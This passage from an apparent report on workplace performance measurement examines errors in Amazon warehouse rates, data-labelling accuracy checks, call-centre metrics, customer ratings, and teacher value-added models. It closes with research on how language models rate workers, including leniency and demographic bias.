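Amazon has said that it does not require employees to meet specific speeds or targets. The committee's majority staff rejected this, citing internal documents and accounts from hundreds of workers, though workers with a grievance were probably more likely to contact them. The staff also acknowledged that expected rates vary with the building, season and job. By the staff's account, Amazon adjusts for some conditions across a whole site, but the packer's time limit did not allow for what was in the box.

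People who label data for AI systems have a different problem, because the standard may be other workers' answers. Miceli and Posada studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. For Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, they analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. They found that the platforms' software judges accuracy in three ways:

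- It shows workers the same item again later and checks whether their answers match.
- It compares their answers with existing labels.
- It compares their answers with other workers' and treats the most common answer as correct.

Their evidence for the third check comes from workers' accounts and earlier research on another platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. They did not confirm the check in the software itself.

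The majority's answer is a reasonable guide when most workers are right and their mistakes are unrelated, but a confusing instruction leads many people to make the same mistake. One Venezuelan worker said most of her errors involved parts of a bathroom, because the English category names did not match what she would call them. If six out of ten workers misread a label the same way, the software marks the four who read it correctly as inaccurate.

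### Small errors at a cut-off

One Amazon worker told the Senate committee's staff that he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over a whole shift, and that time spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting out machine faults counted toward the average. Suppose he scans every 13 seconds through nine hours of work, except for ten minutes when the machine is broken. His average rises to 13.2 seconds, an error of less than 2% that puts him over the limit.

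Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described similar effects. One said that reaching 99.6% of the expected rate could count as underperforming if the manager did not accept the worker's excuse. Another said that clocking out a minute late could mean losing a full hour.

Ranking workers can lead to sanctions without any fixed limit, because someone on every shift ranks worst even if nobody has been idle. According to Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*, documents from a labour dispute at the Staten Island warehouse state that managers must question whoever has the most time off task, and discipline them when appropriate. That time includes toilet visits, conversations with colleagues and navigation errors.

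Rules that allow no mistakes are the most sensitive to errors in the checking. If a worker labels 200 items perfectly but the answer key is wrong for 1% of items, the chance that the software marks at least one correct answer as wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The Aapti Institute, a research organisation, and the German development agency GIZ published a report in 2026 on data work and content moderation, mainly in Africa and Asia. It drew on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations, and one participant said that workers were not allowed a single mistake. Much of the report's evidence is second-hand, and it does not show how many firms have such rules.

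Workers may never learn which error led to a sanction. A Venezuelan worker told Miceli and Posada that a platform had banned him and kept his unpaid earnings even though his accuracy score was high, and that he never found out why.

### Work that leaves no trace

Some work improves other people's figures but not the worker's own. Suppose one call centre adviser takes 12 minutes to calm a customer and solve the problem. A colleague ends a similar call in six minutes, but the customer rings back twice and talks to a different adviser for six minutes each time. The firm has used 18 minutes instead of 12, yet the colleague's handling time is half the careful adviser's. The employer could count repeat calls against whoever took the original call, although some customers ring back about something else.

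A BT interviewee told Dencik and colleagues about an older adviser who listened to customers before starting on their cases. He took longer and missed some targets, and the company eventually managed him out. This is one person's account, and the adviser may have had other faults, but a measure of handling time would count his listening only as delay. The same interviewee said that advisers had to check some customers' circumstances before calling them, but that a new system let managers ask why they had not called sooner.

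Monitoring scores can also miss the work of handling faulty items. One Amazon interviewee thought workers should get credit for this even when they cannot finish processing the item. Setting aside a box with a damaged barcode may save the next person several minutes, but it doesn't raise the first worker's rate.

Monitoring scores also miss the help that workers give one another. Venezuelan data workers write guides in Spanish for their colleagues because many of the platforms' instructions are in English or poorly translated. The guides probably improve the client's data, but the writers' accuracy scores don't reflect this. At Teleperformance in Greece, managers ranked workers in league tables, and one worker said that they were not really a team because everyone performed for themselves. Content moderators could not skip any items in their queue, according to an expert interviewed for the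 Aapti and GIZ report. If a moderator needs a few minutes to recover after a violent video, they make no decisions during that time.

### What a customer's rating measures

Employers have a good reason to collect customer ratings, which can capture patience and courtesy that a call timer cannot. Teleperformance in Greece used customer reviews as one measure of workers' performance. But a customer may be rating the bill, the wait or the adviser's accent instead of the adviser's work. Dencik and colleagues' interviews do not measure how much each of these affects the ratings.

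Price and delay are easier to account for because they affect everyone who deals with the same customers. Suppose a phone company raises its prices, and the billing team's average rating falls from 4.5 to 4.1 while the technical team's stays at 4.5. The average billing adviser now scores 0.4 below the average technical adviser, so the firm could account for the price rise by comparing billing advisers only with each other. It could account for delay by comparing only calls with similar waiting times.

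Prejudice is harder to remove because it affects the worker's ratings on every team. Two advisers might give identical service to 100 customers each. All of the first adviser's customers give five stars, but ten of the second adviser's customers give three because of the adviser's accent, and the rest give five. The averages are 5 and 4.8, so a cut-off of 4.9 penalises only the second adviser. If the employer uses the ratings to set pay, the customers' prejudice reduces that adviser's pay even if no manager shares it.

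An employer can't tell from ratings alone whether customers are prejudiced against a worker's voice or the service was slightly worse. The employer needs other evidence, such as marks from reviewers who read transcripts without hearing the voices. If workers' transcripts earn equal marks but their ratings still differ, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation. A bored or impatient tone could also explain the difference, because transcripts leave it out.

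### The employers' case

Employers can reply that managers without scores also miss circumstances, and may make allowances only for people they like. Cheon and Erickson's interviews give this some support. The tracking system recorded an hour of one worker's work as a break. Her managers believed her, and she considered herself lucky to have a good relationship with them. She thought the same error could cause trouble for others. A rule that corrected the error for everyone would be fairer.

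Managers' knowledge of their staff can also include stereotypes. In 2026 Amazon was testing software that rechecks warehouse staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move to busier areas, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* quoted a manager who asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man would be far better at one job than a small woman of 67. Amazon called the story's premise wrong and said it was piloting the tools at a few sites to give managers better information. The manager had a point, since a worker in an unsuitable job will probably have a lower rate. But the manager also judged what two people could do by their age and size, and a record of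 their work would be a better guide.

Measurement can also expose unsafe or unequal workloads. The Senate committee's staff used Amazon's expected rates to describe the physical strain of the work. A packer sealing 600 packages an hour repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a shift. Without such figures, it is harder to check a complaint that the work is too fast. A log of who picks from the slow aisle can show that one person is always assigned to it.

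Safety monitoring can also help if employers use it well. Researchers at the University of Arkansas and Grand Valley State University interviewed 25 managers about truck safety technology and followed up with drivers. They found, according to Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, that the technology can improve driving when it supports coaching, but that drivers may avoid it, rely on it too much or become less vigilant when firms integrate it poorly. Managers who run such systems are not neutral judges of them, but the findings are not entirely favourable to employers.

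Uniform measures curb favouritism only if managers enforce them uniformly. BT workers told Dencik and colleagues that supervisors changed which statistics they monitored, and one said that managers could always find something in the system to use against someone they wanted to remove. Another described going from 10 or 11 targets to as many as 16. If an adviser has a 90% chance of meeting each of 15 unrelated targets, the chance of meeting them all is 21%. A manager could then find a missed target for about four advisers in five and choose which to pursue.

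### How often scores go wrong

Employers can also argue that such errors are rare and that managers correct most of them. Interview studies cannot settle this, because they do not show what share of scores is wrong. Cheon recruited from online communities where workers often discussed their struggles with the rate. Dencik and colleagues found participants through union contacts and personal recommendations, among other routes, and Miceli and Posada began with workers' groups on social media. People with complaints are probably overrepresented in all three samples. Interviews do show how an error can happen, and they are more convincing when company documents describe the same rule, as with idle time at Amazon.

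Workers' reports can also understate how often scores are wrong. Workers can't report errors they can't see. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, described a worker at a British Amazon warehouse who did not know how the software calculated her rate. Workers also have little reason to complain about errors in their favour, such as a high score that comes from easy calls.

*Algorithmic Management*, Wood's 2021 paper for the European Commission, noted that nobody had yet done large representative research on the subject. Surveys by the OECD and the Commission have since estimated how many firms and workers algorithmic management affects, but did not check individual scores against what had happened.

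An employer could estimate how often alerts are wrong by having reviewers compare a random sample with the video. If 40 of 400 camera alerts were unjustified, the error rate would be about 10%, give or take three percentage points. The reviewers would also need to check a sample of driving that produced no alert, to find unsafe drivers the cameras had missed. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025), a Virginia Tech project, tested whether three other companies' cameras caught unsafe driving. The drivers who spoke to Vice complained about the opposite error, alerts for safe driving.

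## Can a statistical model correct for circumstances? Evidence from teacher ratings

American public schools have done more than most employers to adjust workers' scores for their circumstances. A teacher whose pupils arrive far behind will usually see them finish with low marks, however well she teaches, just as a courier on a slow route delivers fewer parcels. A *value-added model* is a statistical model that estimates a teacher's effect on test scores after adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and background. Economists published the first ones in the 1970s and have since tested them far more thoroughly than most workplace scores.

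The models became a management tool after 2009, when a federal grant programme, Race to the Top, rewarded states for evaluating teachers on performance. *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules* (Taylor, 2026) reports that evaluations under the older system were infrequent, did not measure what pupils learned and rated nearly every teacher good or great.

### What each adjustment is for

The basic equation is

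pupil's score = (*a* × earlier score) + (*b* × background) + (*c* × classroom factors) + teacher effect + error.

Analysts estimate the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from past results. They usually express scores in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the state's score distribution to about the 54th percentile.

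The earlier score summarises whatever shaped the pupil before the school year began, including home life and previous teachers. The model includes a background term because poverty, a disability or learning English can also slow a child's progress during the year, compared with classmates who started at the same level. Classroom factors, such as the number of pupils, affect everyone in the room. The error term covers influences such as a fever on test day.

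Suppose a boy scored 0.40 below the state average last year. With a weight of 0.7 on earlier scores, the model first predicts −0.28 for this year. It then subtracts 0.08 because his family is poor and 0.04 because his class is large, which lowers the prediction to −0.40. He scores −0.25, which is 0.15 above the prediction. The average of these differences across the class is the raw estimate of the teacher's effect. The same subtraction, actual minus expected output, would have largely cleared the courier when the bridges closed.

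The teacher effect is whatever remains after the adjustments, so it includes the effect of any circumstance that the class shares and the model misses. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) lists class size, "high-need" pupils and tutoring outside school among the factors a model may omit. If many parents pay for tutors, their children's teacher gets a better score. The association also notes that teachers get no explicit credit in the scores for encouraging creativity or helping colleagues teach better.

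### Shrinkage

A raw estimate from a small class is unreliable because a few lucky or unlucky pupils can move it a long way. Suppose teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, and pupils' scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5. Analysts can *shrink* each raw estimate towards the average by keeping only this share of it, where *n* is the number of pupils:

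share kept = 0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.5² ÷ *n*)

The first term is the real variation among teachers, and the second is the random error that remains after averaging over the class. For a teacher with a raw estimate of −0.20, the results are:

| Pupils | Standard error of the raw estimate | Share kept | Estimate after shrinkage | Chance that the teacher is really average or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
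| 10 | 0.16 | 47% | −0.09 | 19% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 69% | −0.14 | 5% |
| 75, over three years | 0.06 | 87% | −0.17 | under 0.1% |

The last column assumes that effects and errors follow the normal curve. The three-year row also assumes that the teacher's skill stays constant and that no event, such as a fire alarm during the test, disturbs a whole class at once.

Shrinkage protects teachers of small classes from extreme ratings caused by luck. It also gives some of them too little credit, since an excellent teacher with ten pupils and a raw estimate of +0.20 ends up with +0.09.

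A statistical model can't correct for a circumstance missing from its data. If a school assigns all its newly arrived refugee pupils to one teacher every year, and the model has no data on this, the same error recurs in every class she teaches. As she teaches more pupils, the formula gives more weight to her estimate, so the wrong score becomes more extreme. The American Statistical Association says more generally that extra years of data do not help teachers whom a model systematically undervalues.

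### Whether the adjusted scores measure teaching

If a fourth-grade teacher's high score reflects her teaching, the next fourth-graders at her school should do worse after she moves to another one. Their results should hardly change if the score reflects only the pupils she happened to get. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) used such staff changes, along with school and tax records for more than one million children, and found little bias in models that control for pupils' earlier test scores.

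Their companion paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014), followed the pupils into adulthood and estimated the effect of having a teacher one standard deviation better in a single grade. The chance of attending college at age 20 rises by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and earnings at age 28 rise by 1.3%. The staff-change method gave nearly the same figure for college, 0.86 points, but was too imprecise for earnings. The earnings result therefore depends on comparing pupils with similar records and assuming that no unrecorded difference between them matters.

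Critics worry most about sorting, because principals do not assign pupils to classes at random. Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, tested for sorting using the fact that a fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. In North Carolina data, three widely used kinds of model still showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. Those effects must come from how schools form classes.

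*Assessing the Rothstein Falsification Test* showed with theory and simulations that a model can fail this test without being biased. For example, if principals form fifth-grade classes according to fourth-grade scores, students' fifth-grade teacher assignments will be correlated with their fourth-grade gains. But a model that controls for fourth-grade scores already accounts for this sorting.

The dispute then moved to the staff-change method. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced Chetty and colleagues' results in North Carolina, but found that staff changes coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. With the figures in the shrinkage example, the bias would have a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09. That is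 smaller than the random error in one class of 25, but the bias may not average out over the years. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, applied the staff-change method in Los Angeles and found no bias, even for teachers who moved between schools with very different average scores. Their result held under a range of checks, but it can't fully settle the dispute because it relies on the disputed method.

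Even an unbiased score can be wrong about many individual teachers. According to the American Statistical Association, most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. Even a small share can matter. In the shrinkage example, teachers account for only about 2% of the variation (0.15² = 0.0225), yet a teacher one standard deviation above average and another one below differ by 0.30. But an effect this small is hard to estimate because other influences on scores are much larger. In the few studies that randomly assigned teachers to classes, the correlation between a teacher's earlier score and later pupils' gains was generally below 0.5. The association also warned that rankings are unstable even under the best conditions.

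How much this matters depends on how many years the score covers and how extreme it is. Chetty and colleagues estimated that among primary maths teachers whose three-year scores fell in the bottom 5%, only 3.2% were really above the median. A very low score over three years is therefore fairly strong evidence, at least about test results. But most of this research used scores that had no consequences for the teachers. Once a score affects someone's job, the teacher has a reason to drill pupils for the test, and the score may become a worse measure of how much they learn. Chetty and colleagues and the statisticians both acknowledged this possibility.

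### Which controls to include

Suppose that in a typical year, poor pupils fall 0.10 behind other pupils who had the same earlier scores. One teacher's pupils are all poor, and they fall behind by exactly that much. If the model controls for poverty, her estimated effect is 0, which is average. Otherwise it is −0.10, which could put her well down the ranking.

The informativeness principle favours controlling for poverty, since this helps to separate a teacher's work from conditions she did not create. Leaving poverty out would also give teachers a reason to avoid poor schools, and the American Statistical Association warned that some schools could become hard to staff for this reason. But with the control, a teacher can be rated "average" in a year when her pupils fell further behind. Pupils could have an average teacher every year while the gap kept widening, and the ratings would not show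 it.

One technical problem is that if poor pupils tend to get weaker teachers, a simple model will attribute some of the effect of weak teaching to poverty and rate those teachers too highly. Chetty and colleagues avoid this by estimating the model's weights from comparisons between pupils who have the same teacher. That works if teachers treat their pupils alike. But if most teachers expect less of poor children, the gap between poor and better-off pupils in each class will include the effect of those low expectations, and the model will not lower teachers' ratings for it.

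The rest of the decision depends on values, and data can't settle it. Nearly half of states track pupils' progress mainly with growth percentiles, a related method, and some states add demographic controls because of concerns about equity, according to the PRiME Center's *Student Growth Models*. In *Measuring Academic Growth for School Accountability*, NASBE, an association of state boards of education, argues that judgements of schools should emphasise pupils' progress towards proficiency over comparisons with other pupils. A district could reasonably use the adjusted score to judge the teacher and the unadjusted one to decide which pupils need extra help.

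Other controls can remove part of a teacher's achievement from their score. Adjusting for attendance looks fair because a pupil who misses 30 days will learn less, but some teachers earn better attendance by being good at getting reluctant children to come to school.

### Sheri Lederman's score

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, on Long Island, since 1997. New York scored teachers from 0 to 20 on their pupils' growth. She received a 14, or "Effective", for 2012–13 and a 1, or "Ineffective", the next year. She had no way to appeal, so she sued the state.

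New York's measure used student growth percentiles, which rank each pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar earlier scores. A teacher's score then comes from the average or median rank in the class. Education Week (2016) pointed out that this was not strictly a value-added model. The two approaches have much the same statistical problems.

Lederman argued that the rating was absurd because 61% of her pupils had met the state's English standard and 72% its maths standard, compared with a state average of 31%. The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. The distinction is sound, because a class can score far above average and still learn less in a year than similar pupils elsewhere. According to NYSSBA's *L.I. teacher's lawsuit on evaluation rating is microcosm of issues of APPR* (2015), the state's lawyer told the court that her pupils had done worse than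 98% of similar pupils. An economist from the firm that built the model looked at the 100 teachers whose pupils' earlier scores were most similar to those of Lederman's pupils. Of these teachers, 85 were rated Effective or better and three were rated Ineffective, so having a high-achieving class did not guarantee a bad rating.

Still, the test left the highest-scoring pupils little room to show growth. One of Lederman's pupils had scored 394 in third-grade maths, at the 100th percentile, and the model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The child answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, and scored 377. That result gave Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100, although two wrong answers are very weak evidence about a year of teaching.

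In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), New York's Supreme Court in Albany County, a trial court, found her rating arbitrary and capricious. The judge cited evidence of bias against teachers of very high- or low-performing pupils, her small class, the limited room for strong pupils to improve, and the unexplained fall in her score from 14 to 1. He gave most weight to the fixed share of teachers placed in each rating category. The state rated 7% of teachers Ineffective every year, so some would fail even if every class improved.

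Random error might explain the fall, and her rating returned to Effective the following year. But a state offering this explanation would have had trouble defending a label based on one year's results. Rothstein and another economist, Sean Corcoran, told the court they knew of no published research showing that single-year scores are reliable.

The court vacated the rating but did not rule on the method as a whole. The state had already suspended the use of these scores for employment decisions for four years and created an appeal procedure, which made the wider challenge moot.

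### Houston's secret formula

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a commercial value-added system owned by the software company SAS. From 2012 to 2014, pupil performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district divided each EVAAS score by its standard error and rated a teacher "well below" expectations if the result was under −2.

Dividing by the standard error allows for uncertainty differently from shrinkage. With the figures from the shrinkage example, a teacher with 25 pupils and a raw estimate of −0.21 gets −2.1, and so does a teacher with 110 pupils and a raw estimate of −0.10, whose pupils lost less than half as much. The ratio measures how confident the district can be that a teacher is below average, rather than how far below average the teacher is.

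The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it reported that 20% to 25% of them left in each of three years. Yet SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores. When teachers asked why the district could not recalculate a score, it answered that it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

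The teachers' union and individual teachers sued, and the district asked the court to dismiss their claims without a trial. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused on one point. Many of the teachers had a constitutional right to a fair procedure before losing their jobs, and the court found that they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correctly calculated. It compared them with two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests, and who couldn't have their samples retested because the samples had been destroyed.

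The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores were irrational. The constitutional standard is loose enough to allow what the court called "blunt tools", and Rothstein, one of the teachers' own experts, had agreed there was pretty good evidence linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effects on test results. The ruling therefore concerned whether teachers could check that their scores were calculated correctly, and left open whether correctly calculated scores would have measured good teaching.

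The two sides settled the case that October without a trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel with teachers' representatives to advise on appraisals and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national union. The district said it had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

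### How far states still use such scores

According to Education Week (2019), the number of states requiring teacher evaluations to include data on pupils' growth rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, then fell to 34 by 2019. NCTQ, a policy group that favours the requirement, counted 30 in *As Student Test Scores Show Steep Declines and Widening Opportunity Gaps* (2022). These counts overstate the use of value-added models, because "growth" can also mean progress on a district's own tests or towards goals that a school sets for its pupils.

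Federal law contributed to the retreat. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 bars the federal government from requiring growth measures in teachers' evaluations, as Brookings' *Reading the tea leaves* explained. In 2024, New York dropped its own requirement to use test scores. Its districts have up to eight years to adopt new plans, according to NYSUT, the state's teachers' union, so the old system may last into the 2030s in some places.

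Tennessee kept value-added scores as one of several measures, and new teachers there need high overall ratings in their fourth and fifth years to earn tenure. Taylor found that evaluation alone improved teachers' results by 2.4% of a standard deviation of pupils' test scores, and that the tenure rule added another 2.3% for those subject to it. He measured the improvement with value-added scores too, so some of it could reflect teachers paying closer attention to the test.

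Results elsewhere vary widely. Wyckoff (2026), in *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, reports that teacher evaluation produced meaningful gains in pupils' achievement in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, DC, but little or none in Houston and 44 state systems. He attributes the failures mainly to how governments carried out the policy, not to its design.

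## How do language models rate people's work, and what sways them?

An employer gives a language model an instruction and some documents, and the model returns a score or a paragraph. Unlike a value-added model, a language model has no list of weights for the facts it uses, so to find out which facts affected the score, someone has to change the documents and see whether the score changes.

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) ran three studies of how GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates people. Each study had a clearer standard of good performance than the one before. The model answered only with numbers, so the results concern scores, not written reviews.

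### Ratings without a clear standard

In the first study, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The prompt gave each executive's name and company but no data on results. On a scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"), the model gave about 60% of the executives a 3 and hardly ever gave a 1 or 2. Ratings inside real firms are also lenient and clustered near the middle of the scale.

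These labels have no right answer, since most heads of large companies might really be competent. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale, on which 1 meant the worst fifth of S&P 500 chief executives and 5 the best fifth. However good the executives are, 20% of them belong in each group. The model put 0.2% in the bottom fifth, which is one person where about 100 belonged, and 3.4% in the next. The average rating should have been 3 but was 3.57, even higher than the 3.41 on the vaguer scale.

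The model's ratings spread out when it rated executives in groups of three or five, just as human raters differentiate more when they compare several people at once. Even in groups of five, though, the model put only 0.8% in the bottom fifth, and the average rose again, because the ratings spread mostly toward the top.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model picked up this habit from human writing, in which harsh verdicts on leaders are rare. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Lack of information may also have contributed, since a rater who knows little about someone has good reason to avoid the extremes. But this explains centrality better than leniency, because it gives no reason to prefer a 4 to a 2. AI raters are not always generous. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), an AI manager gave workers lower ratings and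 cut their wages by 40%.

In the second study, on hiring, GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs, aiming each at one of five quality levels. A separate copy of the model then rated them without being shown the intended level. When it rated applications one at a time on the labelled scale, it gave most of the worst ones a 2 or a 3, and its ratings differed from the intended level by an average of 0.75 points. The average difference fell to 0.51 when it rated five at a time.

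When the model rated five applications at a time on the scale based on fifths, it put about 20% at each level, as instructed, but the average gap was still 0.53. Matching the distribution is easier than putting the right application at each level, because a rater who assigned the five scores at random could also match it.

The test was also fairly easy. The same model wrote and rated the applications, and some of them differed in quality more obviously than two competent colleagues' work records usually do. One of the weakest was a single rambling sentence from an applicant who wanted the job because "I need a start in this field".

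Another drawback of rating workers in groups is that an individual's score can depend on who else is in the group. For the same week's work, a courier might get a 2 beside four excellent colleagues and a 4 beside four weak ones. Rilke and Sliwka formed their groups at random, which keeps the groups fair on average, but a courier placed with excellent colleagues may still get a lower score.

### Ratings from a noisy measurement

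In the third study, ratings could be checked against a correct answer. It was based on an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka (2024), who hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to type the text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten on each of ten pages. Other participants acted as supervisors. Each saw how many images a worker got right on one randomly chosen page, and rated the worker from 0 to 100. The rating was supposed to match the percentage the worker got right across all ten pages. The supervisors also knew that the average worker got 42.5% right, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information and asked it the same question.

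Their regressions describe the ratings with two simple rules:

model's rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page score

supervisor's rating = 18.3 + 0.573 × page score, plus 9.7 if the rating sets the worker's bonus

For a worker who got 30% right on the sampled page, the model gives about 36. A supervisor gives about 35.5 on average, or 45 when a bonus is at stake.

The model's rating of 36 for a score of 30% follows the same logic as shrinkage in the teacher ratings. With only ten images, luck alone gives an average worker's page score a standard deviation of √(0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 10) = 0.156, or 15.6 points. That is almost the same as the spread of 15.5 between workers, so a good estimate should lie about halfway between the page score and the average. The model's rule gave the page score a weight of 52.5%. Applying the other 47.5% to the average of 42.5 gives 20.2, the constant in the rule. The model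 therefore came very close to the textbook estimate, although nobody gave it the formula.

Without a bonus, the supervisors' average rule was nearly as good. But two supervisors who saw the same page score often gave very different ratings. The page score and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in the supervisors' ratings and 99% of the variation in the model's.

This inconsistency made the supervisors less accurate. Rilke and Sliwka measured error as the distance between a rating and the worker's true percentage, and controlled for how misleading the sampled page was. The model's error was 8.9 points smaller than the supervisors' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one. When the page score was ten points from the worker's true percentage, the regressions imply errors of about 17 points for the supervisors and 8 for the model without a bonus, and 21 and 8 with one.

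The worker received $1 plus $2 times the rating divided by 100, so the supervisors' extra 9.7 points were worth only about 19 cents. The same sentence about pay changed the model's ratings by less than a tenth of a point. An employer who wants ratings to reflect the work alone would prefer the model. But a conscientious manager may examine the evidence more closely when a rating could lead to someone losing their job, and a model that rates the same way whatever the stakes doesn't add that scrutiny.

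The wording of the scale mattered here too. When Rilke and Sliwka used the labelled scale instead, the model gave 56.5% of workers the middle rating, "Meets Expectations". With the scale based on fifths, leniency and centrality disappeared, even though the model rated each worker separately. The model had enough information to rank the workers, but it had not been given the number of correct images needed to meet expectations. An employer could remove much of the problem by defining the labels.

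The pages had time limits ranging from 17 to 25 seconds, so some were harder than others. The supervisors and the model knew that the difficulty varied but weren't told the time limit for the page they saw, which is an important limitation for the question of context. If two workers both get 42% right overall, but one scores 30% on a 17-second page and the other scores 50% on a 25-second page, the model's rule gives them ratings of 36 and 46. A supervisor with the same information could not have corrected this difference either.

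The study therefore shows that a model can weigh a single measurement well, but not whether a model that knew about the short time limit, or the closed bridges, would adjust its rating by the right amount. The human comparison is also limited, because Rilke and Sliwka compared the model with crowdworkers who had seen one page of a stranger's typing, whereas a depot manager may have watched the same courier for years.

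### Credit and blame

Someone reviewing a good sales month also has to decide why it was good, because a salesperson who worked hard deserves more credit than one who inherited an easy list of customers. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models explain the same outcome differently for people from different groups.

The researchers wrote 400 templates in which a named person succeeds or fails at something, and filled them with names and identities to make about 140,000 prompts. The workplace was one of ten settings, along with education, sport and healthcare. The model had to attribute each outcome to one of Weiner's four causes: effort, ability, task difficulty or luck. The main tests used three openly available models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters).

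For each group, Raj and colleagues calculated

*d* = (*p*(effort) + *p*(ability)) − (*p*(difficulty) + *p*(luck)),

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. If a model puts 40% on effort, 30% on ability, 20% on an easy task and 10% on luck, *d* is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After a success, a positive *d* means that the person gets the credit. After a failure, it means that the person gets the blame.

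The models treated groups differently, most clearly men and women. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but some of their detailed results don't fit that pattern. When the prompt described only one person, the models gave Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women more internal explanations than men from the same groups. White men and Black men both got mostly external explanations. Models often blamed German and French people, as well as Japanese and Korean people, for their own failures. These results are stronger evidence that identity changes the models' explanations than that it changes them in a consistent direction.

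All three models blamed a person more for failing when the prompt also described someone else who had failed. Qwen also gave people, especially East Asian people, less credit for success when the prompt described them in pairs.

A further test added an onlooker who offered an explanation of what had happened. The model's own explanation changed depending on who the onlooker was, and the workplace was among the settings where this effect was strongest. Performance reviews often quote colleagues by name, so a worker's rating could conceivably depend on who wrote the comments.

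However, the prompts contained no evidence about the real cause. A model that must explain why Wei won a competition, given only Wei's name and nationality, has little else to base its answer on. A review file with a year of sales records might reduce such effects, or the model might interpret the records differently depending on the person. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

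The score *d* also combines effort and ability, so a model that credited men's success to talent and women's to hard work could give men and women the same *d*. An employer choosing whom to promote might treat those two explanations very differently. After a failure, *d* does not distinguish a courier who did not try from one who could not do better.

### Names, gender and pay

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) examined decisions closer to those employers make. In this report from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, 20 models chose between two people based on a document about each. Being chosen brought a benefit in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and a loss in the other 12, such as being laid off. Language models wrote the documents, and each pair appeared twice with the gender labels swapped, so neither gender had better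 documents overall.

Across nearly 24,000 favourable decisions, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. The preference was statistically significant in every favourable scenario, including promotions, except two medical ones. Removing the line that stated each person's gender, but leaving the names, reduced the figure only to 54.1%. In the unfavourable scenarios the choice was close to even, with men chosen 51.3% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were very small or absent.

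*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that language models' advice about pay favoured men. When job candidates had identical qualifications and experience, stating that the candidate was male raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408 (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720). Names alone produced a gap in the same direction in all four models tested, but its size differed greatly between them. The experiment tested advice on salary negotiation, not ratings of employees' past work.

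Hiring studies also give mixed results. Researchers including Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton business school changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the models rated women and people of colour above White men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) reports that with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, race and gender changed a candidate's chance of advancing by between −1.4 and +1.7 percentage points.

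A model can favour one gender when choosing whom to promote and the other when proposing a salary, so an employer that uses it for both has to test both.

Newer models can be more biased than older ones. Tech Brew described a hiring simulation that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The more capable models sorted ethnic groups into different jobs more strongly than their predecessors did, because they drew sharper conclusions from a few past outcomes. A model that appraises workers could make a similar error. If it had records showing that the last two couriers from one agency were slow, it might predict that the third would be slow too.

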